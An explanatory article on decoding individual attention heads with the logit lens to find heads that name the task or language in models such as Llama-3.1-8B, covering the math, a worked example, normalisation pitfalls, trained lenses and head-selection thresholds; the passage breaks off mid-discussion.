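# Using the logit lens to find attention heads that name the task or the language

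## Attention heads, task prompts and the logit lens

An attention head is one of many small parallel components inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. Each head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Its output is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but researchers can convert that list into vocabulary words with a technique called the logit lens. For some heads, these words describe the task in the prompt. Such a head yields "cities" and "towns" when the prompt asks about a capital city, and "French" when it requests a French translation. Researchers use these words to pick out heads that may carry the task or the language, then interfere with those heads to see whether the model's answers change.

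### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

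The layers in between do not overwrite the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so every position has a running total, the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (a block that processes each position separately), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$.

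Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a transformed copy of the residual stream from each, and adds up the copies in proportion to the weights. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", a head at the final "is" might put most of its weight on "capital" or on "Japan". One pair of learned matrices determines the weights, and another determines what the head copies from each position.

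The usual formula for attention hides the fact that the heads add up. It joins the short results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the joined vector by a single output matrix $W_O$. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, follow earlier work by Elhage and colleagues in cutting $W_O$ into strips, one per head, which gives

$$\text{Concat}\left[A^1XW_V^1,\dots,A^HXW_V^H\right]W_O=\sum_{i=1}^{H}A^iXW_V^iW_O^i$$

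Here $X$ holds the residual-stream vectors that enter the attention block, $A^i$ holds the attention weights of head $i$, and $W_V^i$ and $W_O^i$ are that head's value and output matrices. The decomposition is exact because it is ordinary block matrix multiplication. Each head therefore has a separate output vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and a researcher can decode, replace or delete it while leaving the other heads in the layer alone. The notation (L16, H25) means head 25 of layer 16. The additive decomposition holds only at the point where the head's output enters the stream. Later layers compute nonlinear functions of the total, so the head's eventual effect on the answer need not be a separate term in any sum.

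### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix normally does its work once, at the very end. But the vectors halfway up the stack have the same length as the final one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the matrix to them too. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with GPT-2 and named the trick the logit lens. In its common form,

$$\text{logits}_\ell = \text{LayerNorm}_{\text{final}}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\,W_U$$

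where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and the normalisation is the one that the model applies before its real output.

The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. In later layers, they became words of the right general kind and then, often well before the last layer, something close to the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an aut", the intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the intermediate guess was "million", which was plausible but wrong.

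The logit lens wouldn't work on every possible model. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the intermediate vectors would then decode to nonsense even though no information had been lost. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models don't do this. First, each layer adds to its input, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the coordinates unchanged. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

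The post also gives an example of information the lens misses. The phrase "when people say plasma" occurs in a text and later begins again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low in the decoded output until the last few layers. The model must have held the information somewhere before then. So we can conclude little from a word's absence under the lens, even though its appearance is evidence that the vector points towards it.

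nostalgebraist decoded the whole residual stream, and in a 2021 update extended the exercise to the separate attention and perceptron contributions within a layer. Dar and colleagues took the idea down to individual heads, though they decoded the heads' weights and not what the heads produce on a given prompt. For each head they built a table of vocabulary pairs. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe an entry in such a table as a score for how strongly the head promotes a target token in its output, given a source token. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and the ones that Dar and colleagues inspected by hand included heads for gender, for geography and for spelling. A table of this kind covers every possible input at once, which is its attraction, but it cannot show what the head did on one particular prompt. For that one has to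 run the model and decode the head's output itself. The justification is the same in both cases: the head adds its output to the residual stream, and if the stream makes sense in vocabulary terms, then the things added to it plausibly do as well.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", the output of head (L16, H25) decodes to "cities", "Cities", "城市" (Chinese for "city") and "towns". "Tokyo" is not among the top words. They call a head a lexical task head if words describing the task appear in its decoded output on enough prompts.

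The prompt contains "city", so the head might just be copying that word forward, although the Chinese word and "towns" already count a little against this. Better evidence against copying comes from "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no such word. On this prompt, the same head again yields "cities", "towns" and "城市". The head isn't specific to cities, because it yields "companies" and "firms" on "The company that produces Mini E is". But "cities" may name the kind of thing the answer is rather than the task, since a question about Japan's largest city would presumably produce the same word. For simple tasks, the two are hard to tell apart.

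### Two ways to pose a task

The two capital-city prompts differ in style. An instruction-based prompt states the task in words, as in "The capital city of Japan is" or "Tell me the capital city of Japan". An example-based prompt gives only input-output pairs, from which the model has to work out the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the rule from the prompt with no change to its weights.

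Two prompts that a person would read as the same question often get different results from a model. Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the same list of antonyms could differ by a factor of four depending on the style and wording of the prompt. This is why they are interested in heads that respond to both styles. If some internal signal for "antonym" exists under every wording, its strength might explain why some wordings work better.

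That explanation depends on a distinction between representing a task, which means having some internal encoding of "give the capital", and carrying it out, which means getting from "Japan" to "Tokyo". In Yang and colleagues' account, separate heads do these two jobs. Answer heads, which they call retrieval heads, decode to the correct answer, and lexical task heads supply the signal that selects "Tokyo" over the model's other associations with Japan, such as "Japanese" and "kimonos".

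Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, had already shown that a model's representation of the task can be separated from the answer. In their illustration, the model sees "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and then a dummy query, "Plum →". They saved the residual-stream vector at the last arrow at an intermediate layer and inserted it at the same layer into a fresh run that contained only "Corn →". The vector came from a run in which corn never appeared, so if the model now answers "Yellow", the vector must have held something like "give the colour" rather than the answer itself, and the later layers must have applied it to corn. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in view, against 10 to 20% for the query alone. Some tasks did much worse. In the small Pythia 2.8B,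 accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 0.76 with the examples to 0.26 with the inserted vector.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Hendel and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run and measures how the prediction changes. The component can be the whole residual stream at some layer or a single head. Todd and colleagues patched single heads. They gave the model examples with the answers shuffled, so that no rule connected input to output, and then set one head's output to its average over examples with unshuffled answers. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. High-scoring heads are called function-vector heads, regardless of what their outputs decode to.

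Steering means adding or scaling chosen internal vectors while a model generates text, to change its behavior. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten top-scoring heads in GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and called the sum a function vector. When they added the function vector for antonyms to GPT-J's residual stream on the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the share of completions containing the antonym of x rose from 0.3% to 67.7%.

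Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. If performance drops, the model was relying on the component. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may supply the same information.

### Where task words first turned up

Researchers found task words in decoded vectors some years before anyone used such words to select heads. Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to their task vectors and, for LLaMA 13B, found words that described the task but did not appear in the prompt. The vector for French-to-English translation had "English" and "translate" among its top 20 tokens. The vector for finding the previous letter of the alphabet had "alphabet" and "preceding", and the one for capitals had "capital" and "cities".

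These lists are messier than a short selection suggests. The top token for French-to-English was "Mason", and "Santi" came well ahead of "English". The lists from other models were worse. For the same translation task, the vector from Pythia 12B decoded to tokens such as "in", "and" and "m", and for capitals it gave mostly single letters. GPT-J's vector for capitals decoded to "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", which are possible answers rather than a description of the task. The method still worked in these models, even when the decoded tokens didn't describe the task. For example, GPT-J named the right capital 72% of the time with the inserted vector, against 19% without it.

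Todd and colleagues found much the same mixture when they decoded function vectors. Most vectors gave the kind of word the task calls for, such as plural nouns for the plural task and past-tense verbs for the past-tense task. The English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Only the antonym vector resembled the later findings, with "counterpart", "negate" and "destroy" near the top, which suggest reversal but aren't the opposite of any particular word.

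They then tested whether the decoded words explain why the vector works, by replacing it with new vectors built to match the top 100 tokens of its decoded output. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. The drop on capitals may be smaller because pushing the output towards city names already helps a lot on that task. The top 100 tokens therefore leave out much of what a function vector contains.

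*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six models. Nadaf made the vectors by subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with examples. Some vectors steered the model to over 90% accuracy but still decoded to what Nadaf describes as incoherent tokens. However, Nadaf scored the decoded output by the share of the top 50 tokens that matched a correct answer, so an antonym vector that decoded cleanly to "opposite" would have scored zero. The result is therefore stronger evidence about answers than about task names. The decoded words can also depend on how the vector is obtained. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that after further training of the function vector for plurals, "plural" appeared among its top tokens, where the original vector had given no such word.

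The observation closest to the study of single heads came from outside the academic literature, in a January 2024 LessWrong post about how a model reverses short runs of numbers. The prompt gave two worked examples, the first of them "0 1 2 to 2 1 0", and left the model to reverse "4 5 6". The author applied the logit lens to the output of each attention block rather than to the residual stream. At layer 15, on the last token, "reverse" was among the top five words, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the author subtracted the vector for "reverse", the model still answered "6 5 4", which suggested that the word might be a side effect of some other mechanism. Alternatively, the task signal may also have been present in related words or in other layers, which the subtraction would not have affected. Because an attention block's output is the sum of all its heads, the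 experiment could not show which heads had produced the word.

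## Decoding one head's output into words

To find out which head wrote a word such as "reverse", a researcher has to separate the outputs of a layer's heads before decoding them. One run of the model provides all the necessary numbers, and the remaining steps are a few multiplications and a sort.

### The procedure

Take head $i$ in some layer, and let $t$ be the last position of the prompt. The head first adds up what it copies from each position, in proportion to its attention weights:

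$$\mathbf{z}^i=\sum_{j\le t}A^i_{tj}\,\mathbf{x}_jW_V^i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector that enters the attention block at position $j$, and $A^i_{tj}$ is the weight that the head puts on that position. The result is short. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so $\mathbf{z}^i$ has only 128 numbers and doesn't fit the unembedding matrix. Multiplying it by the head's own strip of the output matrix brings it to full width:

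$$\mathbf{o}^i=\mathbf{z}^iW_O^i$$

This is the head output. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) compute the same vector differently in *Counting Circuits*. They take the joined vector of all the heads in the layer, set every head's segment except one to zero, and multiply by the whole output matrix.

The last two steps are the ones the model applies before its real prediction, normalisation and unembedding:

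$$\boldsymbol{\ell}^i=N(\mathbf{o}^i)\,W_U,\qquad N(\mathbf{o})=\mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{o}}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{o})},\qquad \mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{o})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d}o_m^2}$$

$N$ is RMSNorm, the normalisation in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ holds these gains. The vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}^i$ holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. The researcher keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues keep ten.

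Ten decoded tokens usually represent fewer than ten ideas, because the vocabulary has separate entries for "city" with and without a leading space, with a capital letter, and in other languages, and these tend to score high together. Long words may also appear only in pieces. For example, on the prompt "The antonym of push is", two late heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decode to variants of "ant", which is presumably the first piece of "antonym" rather than the insect.

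### A worked example

Suppose a model has a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. At the last position of "The capital city of Japan is", one head puts weight 0.75 on "capital" and 0.25 on "Japan". It copies the vector (2, 0) from the first and (2, 4) from the second, so

$$\mathbf{z}=0.75\,(2,0)+0.25\,(2,4)=(2,1)$$

The head's strip of the output matrix has two rows, (2, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1). The head output is therefore

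$$\mathbf{o}=2\,(2,0,-1)+1\,(1,1,1)=(5,1,-1)$$

Its root-mean-square size is $\sqrt{(25+1+1)/3}=3$. With every gain set to 1, the normalised vector is (5/3, 1/3, −1/3). A token's score is the dot product of this vector and the token's column of the unembedding matrix. For "city", the score is $2\cdot\tfrac53+1\cdot\tfrac13+(-1)\cdot(-\tfrac13)=4$.

| Token | Column of the unembedding matrix | Score when dividing by 3 | Score when dividing by 12 |
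|---|---|---|---|
| city | (2, 1, −1) | 4 | 1 |
| town | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Tokyo | (0, 2, −1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| opposite | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | −0.25 |

With $k=2$, the head's output decodes to "city" and "town". The model's answer may well be "Tokyo" instead, because it depends on the sum of this output and the vectors that the other heads and layers add.

### What the ranking leaves out

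The last column of the table uses a different divisor. A head's output is only one part of the residual stream, and the model normalises only the total. So one can divide $\mathbf{o}$ by its own size, which is 3 here, or by the size of the full residual stream at the end of the run, which the table takes to be 12.

The second option has the advantage that the contributions add up. If $\mathbf{h}_L$ is the final residual stream and $\mathbf{o}^c$ is what component $c$ added to it (counting the original token vector as a component), then

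$$N(\mathbf{h}_L)\,W_U=\sum_c\left(\mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{o}^c}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h}_L)}\right)W_U$$

Each term is that component's direct share of the model's real logits. Scores based on each head's own size have no such property.

For the word list, the choice makes no difference. If token $a$ scores above token $b$, then dividing both scores by the same positive number $s$ leaves $a$ above $b$:

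$$\ell_a>\ell_b\;\Longrightarrow\;\frac{\ell_a}{s}>\frac{\ell_b}{s}\qquad(s>0)$$

For the same reason, a word list doesn't show how strongly a head writes. If we shrink the toy head's output to a tenth, (0.5, 0.1, −0.1), the head barely affects the stream, but its list is still "city", "town". Dividing by the head's own size cancels the shrinking, so even the scores are the same as before, 4 and 3. To compare how strongly two heads write, we have to measure the length of $\mathbf{o}$ separately. Yang and colleagues use the Euclidean norm, which is about 5.2 for the original toy output and 0.52 for the shrunken one. The norm is a blunt measure because it counts everything the head writes, including whatever has no bearing on the words in question.

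Probabilities computed from these scores also depend on the divisor. In the example, "city" has a probability of 69% with the first divisor and 34% with the second, so a statement that a head "assigns 69% to city" means little unless the divisor is also given.

The argument holds only if the normalisation formula does nothing but divide. LayerNorm, the older normalisation used in GPT-2, also subtracts the vector's mean, which is harmless here, and adds a learned bias, which can change the ranking because it stays the same size however small the head's contribution becomes. If the toy model has a bias of (0, 1, 0.5) and the other arithmetic is unchanged, "city" still scores higher than "Tokyo" with the divisor 3, by 4.5 to 2.5, but "Tokyo" scores higher with the divisor 12, by 1.75 to 1.5. Anyone decoding a head in GPT-2 therefore has to decide whether to keep the bias and state which divisor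 they used.

The gain can also change the order, because it stretches some coordinates more than others. Gains of 0.1, 4 and 1 would put "Tokyo" first in the example. Published formulas differ in the normalisation step. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the logit lens as the unembedding matrix times the hidden state. This leaves out both the division and the gain, but only leaving out the gain can change the ranking. All 13 models in Yang and colleagues' study belong to families that use RMSNorm without a bias, so the choice of divisor could not have affected which heads they selected.

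### Which position, and how many prompts

Yang and colleagues read each head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. A head's output there can affect the prediction directly, while its output at an earlier position can affect it only if a later head carries it forward.

Reading only the last prompt position misses work that the model does earlier in the text. Che and colleagues give a clear example in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, with a task of counting black dots. They patched in vectors from an image with a different number of dots and checked whether the model's answer switched. Up to about layer 15, patching the image positions switched the answer. After that, the influence of those positions fell sharply and the last prompt position took over, peaking at layer 23. A readout at the last position would have found little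 about the count in the early layers, although the model already had it elsewhere. The same could happen with an example-based text prompt, where some heads may work out the rule at the example answers, well before the final colon.

One can decode the head's output on each prompt separately, or average the outputs over many prompts and decode the average. Because the unembedding is linear, decoding the average vector gives the average of the scores, provided the individual vectors haven't been rescaled first. Words that score high across the prompts keep a high score after averaging, while the scores of words specific to one prompt drop. On "The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the", head (L21, H14) decodes to "guitar" and "guitars" as well as "instrument". Averaging over prompts about pianists, violinists and trumpeters should lower the score of "guitar" and keep that of "instrument" high.

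Averaging has drawbacks, though. It gives most weight to the prompts on which the head writes most strongly, and it hides how often a word appears. The top ten tokens of the average may leave out a token that ranks first on a tenth of the prompts and far down on the rest, and include one that ranks fifteenth on all of them. Yang and colleagues decode each prompt separately and count how many yield a task word. They reserve averages for activation patching, where the aim is to transfer the task without a particular answer.

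Results from single prompts are also noisy. Head (L16, H25) gives a clean list of city words for Japan, but on the Tom Fletcher prompt its top three tokens are "azzi", "Seeder" and a Chinese character for "tomb", with "instruments" fourth.

### Layers and models that the lens reads badly

Some head outputs decode to uninformative tokens. On an example-based prompt for English-to-French translation, (L04, H30) gives "cru", "ierz", "grass" and "etler". On a similar prompt for past tenses, (L02, H14) gives "eken", "bsite" and "-web". There are at least two possible explanations. The head may be unrelated to the task, or it may carry relevant information in a form that the unembedding matrix is poorly suited to decode, because that matrix was trained on the final layer's output.

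*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the plain lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. The usual explanation is that those layers use rotated coordinates, despite nostalgebraist's reasons for expecting otherwise. There is no sharp boundary between the layers where the lens fails and those where it works. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, (L09, H13) already decodes to three spellings of "Python" on a Python coding problem, and "synonym" appears in the list for (L06, H02) among fragments such as "kop" and "atis". The absence of a task word is always weak evidence under the lens, and it is weaker in layers this early than at layer 25.

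The logit lens can also be unsuitable for whole models. The known case is GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI. In a forum comment, Arora describes the lens as decent on GPT-2 in its various sizes but "basically useless" on GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last gives extremely unlikely tokens. Larger GPT-Neo models do slightly better. The token vectors may be part of the reason. In the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, the average cosine similarity between two token vectors is 0.960, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. A similarity of 1 would mean that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. When all the token vectors point nearly the same way, a vector's score against each of them depends mostly on their lengths. Arora found that feeding a token's own vector through the lens always returned the token with the longest vector in GPT-Neo, but nearly always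 returned the token itself in GPT-2.

These observations concern token vectors and the whole residual stream, not single heads. Still, a sensible first step with any new model is to run the lens on the full stream and find the layer at which the decoded words start to make sense.

### Trained readouts

If the unembedding matrix decodes a middle layer poorly, one can train a better decoder. The best-known attempt is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which learns a matrix and a bias for each layer that adjust the residual stream to predict the model's final output. Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to single heads in *Attention Lens*. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they trained a separate matrix that turns the head's output directly into vocabulary scores.

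Each matrix had about 38 million parameters, so the full set had 5.5 billion, far more than the roughly 160 million in the model it was used to read. Training took roughly 1,200 GPU-hours for each of the 12 layers. Applying the same method to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a wider residual stream and a larger vocabulary, would need over 500 billion parameters.

In one demonstration, Sakarvadia and colleagues asked GPT-2 small to correct a sentence's grammar. The top tokens for layer 9, head 8 were mostly punctuation and words like "and" and "of". When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list filled with "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". They judged such lists richer than those from the unembedding matrix, but compared them only by eye and left quantitative tests to future work. Sakarvadia (2024) cautions in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*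 that a trained probe may pick up information that merely correlates with a vector's role in the model, so one should edit the vector and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

Attention Lens may hide what we are looking for in heads that name a task, because it trains each matrix to reproduce the model's final output from one head's vector. If a head writes "cities" whenever the answer will be a city, the training objective rewards the matrix for turning that vector into likely answers such as "Tokyo" and "Paris", and penalises it for "cities", which is rarely the model's next word. A well-trained lens could therefore erase the words that make the head recognisable. Che and colleagues similarly object that forcing a head to mimic the final output can mask its specialised role. Sakarvadia and colleagues had themselves suggested an objective that relates the head's output to the model's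 input, but they had not tried it.

Newer methods need less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) mentions LoRA Lens, a 2025 successor to Attention Lens. LoRA Lens replaces each head's full matrix with a small learned change to the unembedding matrix, and has been used on models with up to 8 billion parameters. HeadLens, by Che and colleagues, avoids training a decoder for each head. It isolates the head's output, applies a learned correction like the tuned lens's, and then applies the unembedding matrix. On a counting example in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top token for heads (L19, H23) and (L26, H26) was the Chinese word for "three".

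HeadLens applies a correction of the form $\mathbf{o}A+\mathbf{b}$, in which the bias $\mathbf{b}$ contributes the same scores whichever head one reads. For a head with a small output, the list may therefore consist largely of words that the bias scores highly. One could check for this by decoding a vector of zeros and comparing the lists. The tuned lens is also trained on whole residual-stream vectors, which are much larger than one head's output and may look quite different.

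Pettyjohn and colleagues' method, OmniLens, handles the outputs of whole attention blocks and perceptrons as well as the residual stream. They trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3. They say the method extends to single heads, but they did not evaluate it on them. Their measurements also suggest that a trained lens can undo a rotation but can't recover a prediction the model has not yet computed. On GPT-2 small, the lenses for the last layer came within 0.04 of the model's final predictions, measured as KL divergence (zero means identical), while those for the first four layers were still about 1.0 away on average.

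### Outputs that later layers must transform

A head may also matter a great deal even if its output doesn't resemble any word. The output might serve only as an input to a later perceptron, which turns it into something that favours the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that such a head scores low under both the plain lens and the tuned lens. Both lenses apply a fixed linear map to the head's output and skip the nonlinear computation that follows. Distinguishing such a head from one that does nothing requires activation patching.

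*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranks heads by their estimated influence on the model's answer, then decodes the top five. Most give words related to the answer, but some influential heads decode to nothing interpretable.

Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch when comparing whole types of component. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they looked for toxic words in the decoded outputs of six types, then intervened on each to try to reduce toxicity. Perceptron outputs showed the fewest toxic words, but intervening there helped most. Perceptron inputs showed many, and intervening there made the model more toxic. Across the six types, the rank correlation between how many toxic words appeared and how much intervening helped was −0.43. With so few points, this is weak evidence of an inverse relation, but it doesn't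 support using the decoded words alone to choose where to intervene.

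## Choosing the word list and the thresholds

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, so every prompt produces 1,024 sets of decoded tokens, too many to sort by eye over a few hundred prompts. Yang and colleagues sort them with a fixed rule. The rule needs three numbers, $n$, $k$ and $p$, and a list of task-naming tokens for each task.

### The rule

The first stage looks at one prompt. A head counts as a lexical task head for that prompt if at least $n$ of its top $k$ decoded tokens are on the task's list. With $n=1$ and $k=10$, the values that Yang and colleagues use, one listed token anywhere in the top ten is enough. The second stage looks at a whole prompt style. A head counts for instruction-based prompts, say, if it passes the first stage on at least $p=10$ percent of the task's prompts in that style. Let $T$ be the list, $P$ the set of prompts and $\boldsymbol{\ell}^i(x)$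 the vocabulary scores of head $i$ on prompt $x$. The head is selected if

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,\big|\mathrm{top}_k(\boldsymbol{\ell}^i(x))\cap T\big|\ge n\,\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{p}{100}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. With 200 prompts, the head needs a listed token on 20 of them.

Each task has two sets of heads, one per prompt style. Yang and colleagues compare the two sets using only prompts that the model answers correctly. They find answer heads with the same rule and three numbers, but check the top ten tokens for the correct answer instead of a task word.

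### What is on the lists

Yang and colleagues publish a list for each of their 17 tasks. The lists vary a good deal in length and in how closely their entries describe the task.

| Task | Printed entries | Some of them |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3 | german, German, Deutsch |
| English to French | 4 | French, french, français, Français |
| Antonym | 8 | reverse, opposing, opposite, 反 |
| Country to capital | 14 | city, cities, -city, capital, capitals |
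| Person to instrument | 18 | instrument, apparatus, device, DEVICE |
| Product to producer | 22 | company, firm, institution, producer |
| Previous item | 22 | previous, before, earlier, last |

Many entries are variants of the same word. The antonym list contains "reverse" twice, probably once with a leading space and once without. A token presumably has to match an entry exactly, since partial matching would make it unnecessary to list variants such as ".company" and "-company" separately.

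Yang and colleagues call the lists predefined and do not describe how they drew them up. The entries look more like words picked from decoded tokens than words from a thesaurus. Few people would think of ".company" if asked to describe the task of naming a product's maker. The same list contains "organisation" but not "organization", though head (L17, H4) decodes to both spellings on a question about the Game Boy Advance. The lists for the two tasks that ask for a country include the Chinese word for "country", but the capitals list has no Chinese word for "city", even though head (L16, H25) produces one.

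If the lists came from decoded heads, the counts are partly circular. A researcher who adds "institution" to the list because a head produced it will then count that head as a match. To avoid this, the researcher can take the words from one set of prompts and count heads on another, or write the list before decoding anything. A program can then add every token that differs from a listed word only in capitals, spaces or punctuation.

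### The capital-city heads

Yang and colleagues print decoded tokens for ten capital-city cases, five for each prompt style. Here is how the first stage applies to five of the heads.

| Head | "The capital city of Japan is" | "Ecuador: Quito; England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" |
|---|---|---|
| (L16, H25) | cities, Cities, 城市, towns, cities: **match** | cities, Cities, towns, cities, 城市: **match** |
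| (L23, H6) | capital, Capital, CAPITAL, Capital: **match** | not shown |
| (L22, H28) | not shown | cities, Locations, Cities, Cities, lands: **match** |
| (L15, H21) | not shown | location, locations, location, located, Location: no match |
| (L29, H31) | city, budget, culture, government, travel: **match** | travel, tour, tourist, tours, tourism: no match |

Head (L16, H25) passes on both prompts. Head (L15, H21) fails because "location" is not on the list, although it fairly describes the kind of question being asked. Someone who thought of the task as "where is the government?" might well have listed it, and the head would then have passed.

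These verdicts are provisional. The printed rows have about five tokens each, but the rule uses ten, so a failing head may have "city" in seventh place. The table also covers only one prompt per style, which is enough for the first stage but gives almost no information about the second.

Head (L29, H31) is the hardest to classify. On the instruction prompt it passes because of one word, "city", which is followed by words for things a city might have. On other tasks it decodes to "sports" and "play" for an athlete, "currency" and "cash" for Algeria, and "piano" and "music" for a set of musicians. It seems to produce words for the general subject of the prompt. For currencies the subject and the task have the same name, so the head matches easily, but for capitals it may produce words about tourism instead. Setting $n=2$ would remove it from the instruction column, at least judging by the printed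 tokens, and would keep (L16, H25), which has three listed tokens on each prompt.

### Changing n, k and p

In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues varied $n$, $p$ and $k$ and counted the selected heads for each task. The counts fall as $n$ or $p$ rises and grow as $k$ rises. These trends are inevitable, because a head with two listed tokens in its top ten also has one, a head that passes on 30% of prompts also passes on 10%, and the top twenty tokens include the top ten. The direction of the changes therefore doesn't support the chosen values.

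If the number of selected heads hardly changed between $p=10$ and $p=40$, most of them would be producing task words on a large share of prompts, and the exact cut-off wouldn't matter much. If the number fell by half between 10 and 15, the set would consist largely of borderline cases. It would also help to know whether the heads that pass a stricter rule affect the model's answers more, which the count doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues describe the three parameters as heuristic and the word lists as subjective.

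Raising $n$ also affects tasks differently. Three matches are easy to get from 22 company words, but on the German list they would require every printed entry. With $n=2$, a head can pass by producing "city" and "City", which differ only in capitalization. Requiring two different words, such as "opposite" and "reverse", would better test whether the head's output is about the task, but it would be useless for English to German, where there is effectively only one word to find.

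The same differences make it hard to compare head counts between tasks. A task with a longer list has more ways to match, so a higher count might reflect the list rather than the model. Yang and colleagues chart the counts for each task in eight models, with both prompt styles for six of them. Models also differ in their total number of heads, so a share of all heads is more informative than a raw count when comparing them. The totals are 672 in gemma-2-9b-it, 784 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1,472 in gemma-2-27b-it, 2,560 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

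It is safer to compare two versions of one model, because they have the same vocabulary and number of heads, so the same word lists can be used for both. Yang and colleagues did this for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On most tasks, the untuned versions had fewer lexical task heads, though these largely overlapped with the heads in the tuned versions. So instruction tuning may strengthen these heads or bring a few more over the threshold, but it doesn't create them.

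### Lists written by other models

To check whether their choice of words had shaped the results, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta to write lists for the same tasks. They compared how many heads each list selected. They also compared the layout of the heads selected by their original lists with the layout of those selected by the three new lists combined. They found the results comparable and concluded that their lists were fairly comprehensive.

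This is decent evidence that the original lists were not idiosyncratic. If the authors had gathered odd tokens from the heads they wanted to find, lists written without that knowledge should have selected noticeably fewer heads. The check is weaker evidence against false matches, because all the lists could contain the same ambiguous words. For example, "last" is a natural entry for the previous-item task, whoever writes the list.

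Two lists can also select similar numbers of heads without selecting the same ones. If each selects 40 heads, they might share 38 or 12. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number selected by at least one list would measure the overlap for each task, giving 0.90 for 38 shared heads and 0.18 for 12. Combining the three lists also makes the comparison a little easier to pass, because the combined list selects every head that any of the three would select.

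### How often chance alone gives a match

Suppose a head had nothing to do with the task and its top ten tokens were a random draw from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a list of $m$, the probability of at least one match is

$$1-\binom{V-m}{k}\Big/\binom{V}{k}\;\approx\;\frac{km}{V}=\frac{10\times 20}{128{,}000}\approx 0.16\%$$

for a list of 20 tokens and a vocabulary the size of Llama-3.1's. That is small for one head. For 1,024 heads, we would expect 1.6 accidental matches on every prompt, and for the 5,120 heads of the 70-billion-parameter model, about eight. A single prompt is therefore a poor basis for selecting heads, even if the tokens look convincing.

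With enough prompts, the second stage removes nearly all accidents of this kind. If the draws on different prompts are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution.

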